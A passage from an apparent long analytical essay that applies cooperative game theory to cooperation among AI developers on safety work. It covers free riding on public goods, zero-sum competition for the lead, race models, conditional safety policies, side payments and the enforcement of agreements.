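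Alonso-Meijide and colleagues prove that a convex game in this sense can have only negative externalities. The empty coalition is worth zero however the developers group themselves, so dividing its outsiders adds nothing. Convexity then implies that dividing the outsiders of any other coalition cannot lower that coalition's worth, so no coalition can gain when outsiders merge. A free rider, however, does gain from such mergers. In the five-developer model, a lone developer's payoff rises from 4.5 to 16.5 when the other four merge. The paper's core results for convex games therefore do not apply to coalitions whose safety work benefits outsiders.

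The model also fails their version of superadditivity. With three developers, a pair is worth 6 in total, and a developer outside a pair gets 4.5. The definition assigns 4.5 to A by assuming that B and C merge, and 4.5 to B by assuming that A and C merge. It then requires the pair AB to be worth at least 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. Those two mergers cannot both happen, so failing this test is no argument against the grand coalition, which remains the most productive grouping.

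### How much of AI safety is a public good

Nobody can be excluded from a public good, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* distinguishes this from a club good, which others can also use without loss but which its owners can withhold. The case for calling AI safety a public good is strongest for the outcome, because a world without AI catastrophes benefits every developer, including those that did nothing to bring it about. The case is more mixed for the means of achieving that outcome.

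| Result of joint safety work | Can members withhold it? | Does sharing leave less for members? |
|---|---|---|
| A prevented catastrophe | No | No |
| A published method | No | No |
| An incident feed | Yes, until the incidents become public | Hardly |
| A private test set | Yes | Somewhat, since each new user makes a leak more likely |
| Compute and evaluators' time | Yes | Yes |

A private test set is useful partly because few people have seen it. If its questions leak into training data, models may pass without being safe. Its owners therefore have a reason to restrict it even if they do not mind helping a rival. A developer that stays out of an incident feed loses access to the members' reports, and the members lose access to its reports.

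Withholding some of the benefit can be enough to keep the grand coalition together. In the five-developer model, suppose that outsiders get only a fraction f of the coalition's work, while members share all of it. If the other four carry on, a leaver gets 0.5 + 16f, which is no more than 12.5 if f is 0.75 or less. The coalition is then stable if it can withhold a quarter of the benefit. For n developers the limit is

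f ≤ (n + 1) / (2(n − 1)),

which is 70 percent for six developers and 61 percent for ten. It never falls below half.

*The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* (Abe and Funaki, 2018) proves a more general result for public goods that spill over only in part. It assumes that the others do not regroup after a departure, and that each additional member of a coalition benefits its members more than it benefits outsiders. If the extra benefit to members also never shrinks as the coalition grows, the grand coalition is stable and no other grouping is. In the five-developer model, these assumptions hold when f is below a half. They fail when spillovers are full, which is why a leaver could get 16.5.

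Developers can discourage free riding without keeping all their safety work secret. They could publish their methods and reserve the test sets, incident feed and evaluators' help for members. If every developer joins, the restriction does no harm because it excludes nobody.

The threat to withhold resources is harder to carry out once somebody has left. Suppose access to the incident feed would lower the leaver's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and such an accident would cost each remaining member $1 billion in lost business and stricter regulation. Sharing the feed would then be worth $10 million to each of them. They would probably share it, and a leaver could count on that. The threat is therefore most credible for material that saves the outsider money but has little effect on its chance of causing a serious accident. For material that would prevent such an accident,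 the members might do better to sell access than to refuse it.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* notes that companies can use intellectual property to restrict new safety techniques for a while, but that the knowledge eventually influences the whole field, where open publication has been the norm. Developers may also withhold safety methods that make models more capable in order to protect a commercial lead, whether or not doing so helps hold a coalition together.

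Some sharing needs no coalition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, points to research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. The model allows for this, since a developer working alone still contributes 1. A developer with more at stake would contribute more. If A gained 3 from each unit of work and the other four gained 1 each, then without cooperation A would contribute 3 and the others 1 each. The total would be 7, compared with 35 under full cooperation.

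Even a grand coalition would do too little safety work from the public's point of view. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on third parties or are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the five-developer model, if each unit of safety work also brought people outside the industry a gain of 5, the best contribution from each developer would be 10, but a coalition that counted only its members' gains would have each contribute 5.

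A government could deal with free riding by making membership compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring all developers to insure themselves through a mutual they owned together would in effect make them join a joint venture on safety research. REACH worked on a similar principle. If membership were compulsory, a developer could no longer leave and collect 16.5, so the coalition could publish everything it learned.

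## Competition for the lead as a zero-sum component

Competition tends to hurt outsiders, unlike safety work, which tends to help them. Developers want to be ahead as well as safe. No agreement can put all of them in front, so this part of what they want is zero-sum, and whatever one gains, the others lose. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe every company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A coalition can survive some of this rivalry, and the facility example shows roughly how much.

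### Constant-sum games

A game is constant-sum if

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S,

where N∖S contains the developers outside S. If any coalition in such a game is worth more than its members are worth separately, the core is empty:

1. Suppose that an allocation x is in the core. Developer i gets at least what it could secure alone, so xᵢ ≥ v({i}).
2. The other developers get at least v(N∖{i}), which equals v(N) − v({i}). This leaves at most v({i}) for developer i.
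3. Every developer therefore gets exactly v({i}).
4. A coalition worth more than its members are worth separately then gets less than it could secure by leaving. So x is not in the core after all.

The earlier example of a $12 million testing contract, open to any majority of five developers, is a game of this kind. The two developers left out can always draw away one of the winning three with a better offer. This problem does not arise when there are only two developers. In a constant-sum game they get the same total together as apart, so cooperating creates no surplus for them to dispute.

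AI development is only partly zero-sum, because a shared facility or a prevented accident can benefit everyone. The key quantity is the size of the zero-sum part relative to the rest.

### A market prize in the facility game

In the version of the facility example where the large facility costs $6 million, the three developers together save $9 million by sharing it. A pair saves $5 million, so an equal split among the three is stable.

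Now suppose that any two or more developers acting together also win business worth R million, which a developer acting alone cannot win. A single developer is still worth 0, a pair is worth 5 + R, and all three are worth 9 + R. The game is superadditive for every R, because two single developers raise their total from 0 to 5 + R by merging, and adding the third raises it by another 4 regardless of R.

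For the core to be non-empty, the three developers must have enough to satisfy all three pairs:

2(9 + R) ≥ 3(5 + R), which simplifies to R ≤ 3.

| Prize R ($ million) | Per developer, all three together | Per developer, in a pair | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Non-empty |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Only the equal split |
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | Empty |
| 12 | 7 | 8.5 | Empty |

The prize is the same size however many developers share it. The third developer adds $4 million to the total, and an equal split gives it 3 + R/3 million dollars. Once R exceeds 3, it receives more than it adds, so the other two do better without it. Those two would leave even though splitting up raises the industry's spending on facilities from $6 million to $10 million.

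An exit fee of (R − 3)/3 for any departing coalition, or a public grant of (R − 3)/2, would restore stability. If the prize R is $12 million, the fee would be $3 million and the grant $4.5 million.

A $3 million limit on the prize is tiny compared with a frontier developer's sales, but the limit grows with the value of pooling. If all three developers together save w and a pair saves p, the core is non-empty when the prize R is at most 2w − 3p. If w and p were both a hundred times as large, the limit would be $300 million.

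### How a pair could take the prize

A and B could take C's customers by writing a safety standard that C cannot meet. The standard might require tests on data that only A and B hold, or security hardware that C would need two years to install. If large customers then buy only from developers who meet the standard, C loses their business to A and B. The standard may also make models safer, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether A and B meant to exclude anyone.

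OpenAI's 2019 essay on cooperation gives the example of lead-free solder, which electronics manufacturers had to adopt to sell in the European Union. They therefore had little to fear from a rival that kept using lead. Such a condition of entry protects careful firms when a regulator sets it, but it can exclude them if their rivals set it. Any standards body that developers set up would therefore need rules about who decides what the standard requires.

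A large prize does not always threaten the coalition. If customers trusted only a certificate that all three developers had agreed on, a pair could not win R by leaving, and the prize would help hold the three together. The prize would also pose no threat if A were so far ahead that it would win R with or without partners, because A would keep the prize and the three could divide their savings as before. R therefore measures only the business that developers can redirect by choosing their partners. An open standard that C could meet at a reasonable cost would reduce R without shrinking the market.

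### Race models

Earlier work on AI competition mostly asks how much safety a developer gives up to win. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

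With two teams that both know the leader is ahead by Δ, the mechanism is simple:

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also s − Δ.
2. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s.
3. It stays behind if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. Suppose the lead, Δ, is 0.2. If losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.4, the chance is 50 percent, and if e is 0.2 or less, it is zero. All the danger in this model comes from the zero-sum component, because a follower that does not mind losing has no reason to reduce its safety level.

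In the full model, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which is a problem for proposals to make the race more transparent. Felstead cites the enmity result as a reason for developers to collaborate, since working together may make them less hostile.

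Askell, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield moved the question from a single decisive race to ordinary product markets in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the paper behind OpenAI's essay. In one scenario, a company releases an image-recognition model without enough testing because it fears a competitor will reach the market first. Unlike enmity in the 2013 model, this pressure depends on institutions that people can change. A maker of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the standard, because its product would not fit most devices. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators created and funded their own private regulator, since an accident at one plant could damage public trust in all of them. Trust between companies can also break down, because one company's defection gives the others a reason to defect.

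In Young's 2025 model, rivalry lowers a developer's payoff by ξ for every unit of capability that its rivals have. For full cooperation to be an equilibrium, ξ must be less than μ(β − γ), where β is the rate at which shared progress adds to common knowledge, μ is the value of that knowledge to each developer, and γ is the boost that sharing gives to a developer's own progress. But ξ must be large enough to make punishment credible, so cooperation requires a moderate amount of rivalry. The lower limit is doubtful. Young only sketches the proof, and the sketch treats the loss from punishment as a payoff. It also relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, although audits in the model miss one defection in five.

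Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms gives more hope for self-restraint, which is the only equilibrium when the shared risk is high enough. In the prize example, the core is empty because two developers can join forces against a third, and none of these models allows that. The models are more informative about how strongly developers are tempted to race, and the companies' own policies provide some evidence on that point.

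### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In a later announcement about legal requirements, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

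Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second justification. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of capability, because doing so would trigger burdensome measures or even a pause.

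The version in force from July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
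| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the 2013 model, where a developer with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions and still win. Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in that model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not bound itself to do so. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

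Published clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival does can help hold a coalition together. A developer that leaves a safety agreement gains less if the others relax their safeguards in response, and the clauses make that response more believable. However, if the threat fails to deter a developer from leaving, carrying it out makes everyone less safe. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk limits this damage, but it also weakens the threat by restricting how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards.

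Geoffrey Irving proposes a different way to make caution conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026), one developer stops its capability research first, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. This would reveal whether the others are willing to stop, whereas a company that waits for strong evidence about its rivals may wait forever. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause, because keeping the promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. Anthropic's first two commitments have the same weakness. (Agreements among several developers to slow down also raise antitrust questions, which a pause by one company avoids.)

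### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation in full. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment and related work. Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic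 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The delay followed earlier training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) described in September. Some in the industry attributed those pauses to the employees' statement, which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's other research continued, and in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

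Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later models. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company continues it as AI automates more of AI research, in which case it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström (2026) considers even this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

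These estimates measure progress in capabilities and leave out commercial costs, such as customers who switch to a rival's newer model. They also do not show what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its compute for later stages of training anyway. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that developers place little value on the lead. It is also consistent with a developer valuing the lead highly but losing little of it through the delay.

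### Does the market reward safety?

Amodei argues that competition can also push developers towards safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the aim of making AI companies compete on safety, a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

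If customers value safety for its own sake, a pair will also find it harder to take the whole prize. Suppose that a developer shut out by the other two would still keep r million of the business. A pair then wins only R − r, and the condition for a non-empty core becomes

2(9 + R) ≥ 3(5 + R − r), which simplifies to R ≤ 3 + 3r.

If every developer could count on keeping $1 million, the coalition would be stable with a prize of up to $6 million instead of $3 million.

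*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after its announcement, to $98.85. This is weak evidence that investors did not react badly to the announcement, because the shares were already recovering from below $83 the week before and the rise covers only a few hours of trading.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can be aligned, and points out that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which induces others to do both. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that the strategy works best for the leading company but that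 being ahead also speeds up the field. A developer that wants to set an example therefore has an additional reason to value the lead, so R may be larger for that developer than its commercial interests alone would suggest.

Developers can also compete for a reputation for safety. If customers choose whichever developer seems safest, only one can have that advantage, and it has a reason to keep its best tests to itself, because a practice no longer sets it apart once rivals have matched it. Competition on safety may then improve each company's safeguards while making the companies less willing to pool their work. This problem would be smaller if customers demanded a certain level of safety and did not care which developer exceeded it by the most.

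Liability rewards a company's level of safety rather than its rank, because what it owes depends on the harm it causes. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability law but does not think it sufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability could still do a lot to stabilise a coalition if pooling made accidents less likely. Suppose lower expected damages raised the value of sharing the large facility from $9 million to $12 million, while a pair still saved $5 million. The largest prize the coalition could withstand would rise from $3 million to $9 million. If the pair's saving also rose by $2 million, however, the limit would stay at $3 million. Liability therefore stabilises the grand coalition only if the third developer's participation substantially improves safety.

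## Transferable utility: can developers compensate one another?

Every stable division so far has depended on developers transferring value to one another so that each receives its share. Without these transfers, joint work may not give each developer that share. The developer that contributes most may benefit least, and it will stay only if the others can compensate it.

### A coalition that depends on a payment

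Suppose that A can secure $3 million alone, and B and C can secure $1 million each. A can secure $5 million with either partner, B and C can secure $4 million together, and all three can secure $12 million. But pooling itself gives $1 million to A, $5 million to B and $6 million to C, perhaps because A already has the best tests and gives more help than it receives.

A will leave unless the others pay it at least 2. If B and C pay 1 each, the division becomes (3, 4, 5).

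| Coalition | What it could secure by leaving | What it gets after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| A and B | 5 | 7 |
| A and C | 5 | 8 |
| B and C | 4 | 9 |

No coalition could do better by leaving, so the division is in the core. B and C could together pay A up to 7 before they would do better as a pair, and the Shapley value would set the payment at 4. If nobody can pay, A leaves, B and C carry on together, and the three earn a total of 7 instead of 12.

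The coalition can survive even if most of the payment is lost before it reaches A. A needs 2 and the others can give up 7, so it is enough for two-sevenths of what they give up, or about 29 percent, to reach A.

### What the assumption requires

Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions behind the single number v(S). One is a rule of the game: players may pay one another. The other concerns preferences: each player's utility has the form

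u(x) + m,

where x is the outcome of the joint work, u(x) is what that outcome is worth to the player, and m is the money it gains or pays. Nobody hands over utility itself. Money changes hands, and because every player's utility rises or falls by exactly the sum involved, utility appears to move too.

The formula implies that a developer's willingness to pay for a safety result does not depend on how much money it has. That is roughly true when payments are small relative to income, as dues for a test suite would be. Compensation for a long pause could be too large for this to hold. A small developer might badly want a rival to pause but be unable to pay what the pause would cost the rival.

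When outcomes are uncertain, developers must also be risk-neutral, which means valuing a 50% chance of $2 million as much as $1 million for certain. Kaneko and Wooders defend this assumption for situations that recur, where gains and losses average out, but no later gains can offset a catastrophe that ends the company.

The formula also leaves out what rivals do with the money. Suppose A spends its payment on a more capable model, and every dollar it receives costs B and C another 50 cents in lost sales. A payment of 2 to A then costs them 3 in total. This coalition could easily cover that, but one with a smaller surplus might not.

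Payments can also destabilise an agreement. In an example adapted from Kaneko and Wooders, three developers choose a testing standard by majority vote. Standard X is worth 10 each to A and B and nothing to C, while standard Y is worth 15 to C and nothing to the others. Without payments, A and B choose X, and neither has any reason to reconsider. With payments, C can offer A 11 to vote for Y and still keep 4. B can then pay A 2 to return to X, which leaves A with 12, and C can then bid for B's vote. The core is empty because some pair of developers can always do better by abandoning the current agreement. A joint safety body might therefore allow members to pay one another for work but not for votes.

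### Cash, compute, access and staff

Developers have several things to pay with, and cash comes closest to what the theory requires.

| Payment | Main advantage | What it fails to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dues | Any developer can use it, in any amount | A lead in the market, or safety from a catastrophe |
| Compute | Helps a developer that cannot buy enough chips | Its full value, if the recipient's software suits other chips |
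| Model access | Reveals what outsiders cannot learn | Anything the recipient could resell or give back |
| Staff time | Brings experience that nobody has written down | The staff's loyalty, or their silence when they return |
| Shares | Give the recipient an interest in the payer's success | Control, if the shares carry no vote |

Payment in kind can be worth more to the recipient than to the giver. If C has idle compute that it could rent out for 1, and A would otherwise pay 2 for the same amount, C can give A the compensation it needs at half what it would cost in cash. Sharing model access often has the opposite effect, since exposing a model's weak points to a rival may harm the owner more than it helps the rival.

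A promise of compute also depends on the supplier's priorities. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, first.

### Shares in one another

Several developers already own parts of their rivals, but they bought the shares as investments, not as payment for safety work. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg. Both also sell their own models. Amazon has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI for roughly 5 percent of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it released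 seven models of its own in June 2026, according to 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to own part of the other.

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such stakes hedges on the investors' own AI work. A hedge should make an investor mind less if its rival wins, which is what enmity measures in the 2013 race model. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that model gave an 80 percent chance of disaster. Now suppose that the follower owns 13.4 percent of the leader:

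1. If the leader wins safely, the follower gets 0.134 instead of nothing, so its enmity falls to 0.866.
2. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.2/0.866, or 0.23, without tempting the follower to overtake.
3. The chance of disaster falls to 77 percent.

Lowering it to 50 percent would require a stake of 60 percent. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that Google's contract with Anthropic capped Google's stake at 15 percent.

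An investor with stakes in two developers may not want what is best for the pair. Suppose a joint project would cost Anthropic $20 million and gain OpenAI $50 million. Together they would be $30 million better off, but Amazon would lose $2.9 million on its Anthropic stake and gain only $2.5 million on its OpenAI stake, so it would favour the project only if OpenAI compensated Anthropic. Amazon could not vote for the project at Anthropic anyway, since its shares there, like Google's, carry no votes.

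Other ties may matter more than the shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. If Anthropic paused training, it would save little on these contracts, and its suppliers would still collect the minimum. The prospectus says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that this creates conflicts of interest. On the whole, the shares seem to align the companies' interests only weakly.

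If A were compensated in shares, they would have to be shares in B and C themselves. Shares in a joint testing venture would be worth little, because B and C would gain mainly from avoiding accidents in their own businesses, and those gains would not be part of the venture's profits.

### Stability without payments

If developers cannot pay one another, the game has non-transferable utility. Each coalition S then has a set V(S) of every list of payoffs its members can reach, instead of a single number v(S). An allocation is in the core if all the developers together can reach it and no coalition can reach something better for all its members.

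In the opening example, suppose that A gets 2 and its partner gets 3 when A works in a pair, and that B and C get 2 each when they work together. If all three developers pool their work, A gets 1, B gets 5 and C gets 6. Without payments between developers, A rejects pooling because it gets 3 alone. The stable outcome is then (3, 2, 2), with A alone and B and C as a pair, so the core is not empty even though the three developers don't pool their work. With payments, every allocation in the core divides the full 12 that they get by pooling.

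Herbert Scarf extended balancedness to games without transferable utility in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967). Such a game is balanced if, for every balanced collection of coalitions, all the developers together can achieve any list of payoffs, one for each developer, whenever each coalition in the collection could give its own members their payoffs on the list. The weights still identify the balanced collections but no longer multiply payoffs.

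Scarf proved that every balanced game of this kind has a non-empty core. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gives a shorter proof, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Raise the developers' payoffs until no coalition could improve on them for all its members, but at least one coalition could still deliver its members' part. Many lists of payoffs lie on this boundary.
2. A topological result, which generalises Sperner's lemma about labelled triangles, shows that on at least one of these lists, the coalitions able to deliver their parts form a balanced collection.
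3. Because the game is balanced, all the developers together can reach that list.
4. No coalition can improve on it, so it is in the core.

Scarf's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the original facility example shows if developers can only share savings equally. Any pair could give each of its members 2.5, but all three together could give each developer only 2, so the game is not balanced. Yet A and B sharing a facility without C is still a stable arrangement, because C can no longer offer either of them a larger share to leave.

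Predtetchinski and Herings (2003) found a necessary and sufficient condition for the core to be non-empty when utility is not transferable. With transferable utility, members can always trade payoffs one for one. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, explain that the newer approach lets the rate of exchange vary with the payoffs.

Barter can also produce a stable agreement. Shapley proves that a game is balanced if its players trade and produce goods that they can divide and combine freely, and if each player likes any mixture of two bundles at least as much as the bundle it likes less. The proof averages what each player would hold in the coalitions of a balanced collection. These averages use no more than the players have between them and leave each player at least as well off as in its worst coalition in the collection. Developers who swap compute for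 engineers' hours might meet these conditions, but they could not divide a secure facility this way. The result also assumes no spillovers.

A rule for dividing gains may look fair and still give some parties a reason to leave. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies parties that can help one another but cannot make payments. In one example, each of three players can secure 3 alone, and A and B can secure 5 each by helping one another, but C has little to offer them. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67. A and B would therefore leave, since they can get 5 each without C. The division (5, 5, 3) is stable, but it gives C no more than C could secure alone.

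### When developers disagree about the risk

Developers may also disagree about what the joint work is worth. Suppose A puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 20 percent and B puts it at 1 percent. Each would lose $20 billion in a catastrophe. Joint testing would cut the risk by a tenth and cost each of them $50 million.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk, by its own estimate | 2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
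| Value of that reduction | $400 million | $20 million |
| Net value after costs | $350 million | –$30 million |

B would refuse to take part without payment, but if A paid it $100 million, both would expect to gain. If both had put the risk at 1 percent, the project would have been worth only $40 million to them in total, less than it cost. The disagreement does no harm here, and A's higher estimate of the risk makes the deal possible.

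Disagreement about risk can also make conditional promises cheap. Suppose B promises to pause if a test finds a specified danger, and the pause would cost B $1 billion. B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the test will find the danger, so its expected cost is $10 million. A thinks the chance is 20 percent and would value the pause at $2 billion, so it would pay up to $400 million for the promise. But if the test does find the danger, keeping the promise will cost B the full $1 billion, so the promise is worth little to A unless B has to keep it.

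The timing of payments matters too. If a catastrophe would cancel all debts, A values $100 million due in ten years at $80 million and B values it at $99 million, ignoring interest. Deferred payments therefore work well when A, the more worried developer, pays B, because the promise costs A less than it is worth to B. When B owes A, the promise is worth almost a fifth less to A than it costs B. The same applies to payment in shares, whose value also lies mostly in the future.

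The same disagreement can prevent a deal when the sacrifice is larger. Suppose an immediate pause by B would remove the whole risk but cost B $5 billion. The pause would be worth $4 billion to A and $0.2 billion to B, so no payment could make both accept it. If B shared A's estimate of the risk, the pause would be worth $8 billion to them in total, and they would agree to it.

People who disagree about a probability can often bet on it, but nobody could collect on a bet after a catastrophe. Developers could bet on lesser events, such as a serious accident, though these may provide little evidence about the largest risks. Beliefs are also harder to audit than costs. If unworried developers receive payments for joining, B has a reason to seem less worried than it is, and A has a reason to hide how much it would pay.

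Doubts about a partner also reduce the gains from trade. Treutlein notes that differing beliefs about the other parties can act as a tax on trade. For example, A and B might each be able to give up 3 units of utility to provide help worth 4 to the other. If each sees only a 70 percent chance that the other will deliver, each expects to receive 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would give up, so each declines.

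A bargain that depends on disagreement about risk may collapse when new evidence appears. In the joint testing example, A and B expect a combined net gain of $320 million when each uses its own estimate of the risk. They would gain $700 million if A's estimate is right, but lose $60 million if B's is. Research that persuaded B to accept A's estimate would strengthen their coalition, but A would no longer have a reason to pay if the research showed it that B was right.

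## Binding agreements, antitrust law and verification

An agreement holds after a developer changes its mind only if the developer cannot back out, which is an assumption built into the core. If a division of the gains is in the core, no coalition has a reason to leave openly, but a developer can still stay in, take its share and fail to deliver its own part. In the first example, A and B could net $14 million from a shared test suite, but each would gain another $1 million by withholding its half of the money. They can count on the $14 million only if something prevents this.

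### Keeping promises without a contract

A and B may keep the promise even if no court will enforce it, because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose they build a new suite every year, and each permanently stops paying once it discovers that the other has withheld.

1. By withholding for one year, A gets 9 instead of 8, a gain of 1.
2. If B finds out, A gets 4 instead of 8 in every later year, a loss of 4 a year.
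3. Let q be the chance that B finds out, and let δ be the weight that A puts on a payoff one year away. A keeps its promise if 1 ≤ q × 4δ/(1 − δ).

B faces the same condition, since it also gains 1 at first and loses 4 a year afterwards. Alternatively, each developer could post a deposit of at least 1/q, which it forfeits if the other catches it withholding.

| Chance of discovery | Weight on next year's payoff needed for repeated dealing | Deposit needed instead ($ million) |
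|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 2 |
| 10% | 71% | 10 |

Developers can easily tell when a partner has not paid its dues, but it is much harder to tell whether the partner has lent its best engineers or reported every dangerous test result.

Robert Aumann proved a general version of this in 1959. If players are patient enough and can see everything the others do, the outcomes of the repeated game from which no group gains by deviating are those in the "beta-core" of the one-shot game. The beta-core assumes that a group that deviates expects the other players to hold its payoffs as low as they can. This is close to the alpha assumption and fits shared safety work just as badly.

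Repeated dealing also works badly when most of what is at stake is decided at one moment. A developer that expects to pull decisively ahead within a year has little reason to care how its rivals treat it afterwards. If A and B both know which suite will be their last, neither has a reason to pay for it, so neither has a reason to pay for the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Deposits do not depend on developers valuing future payoffs, but somebody has to hold the money and decide whether a developer has broken the agreement. Each deposit also has to be as large as the developer's possible gain from breaking the agreement, which could be billions of dollars for a joint pause.

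The remaining option is enforcement from outside. A government can impose the duty itself, as the European Union did with REACH. In the United States, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Such a law would not enforce the developers' bargains with one another, but it would help them find out who had kept to them. (The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.)

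If developers rely on an ordinary contract to bind themselves to a pause, antitrust law can cause two problems. Signing the contract may expose them to damages, and a court will not normally order a company to carry out an agreement that itself breaks antitrust law. The developers could then be back in the prisoner's dilemma even if they all want the pause.

### What American antitrust law allows

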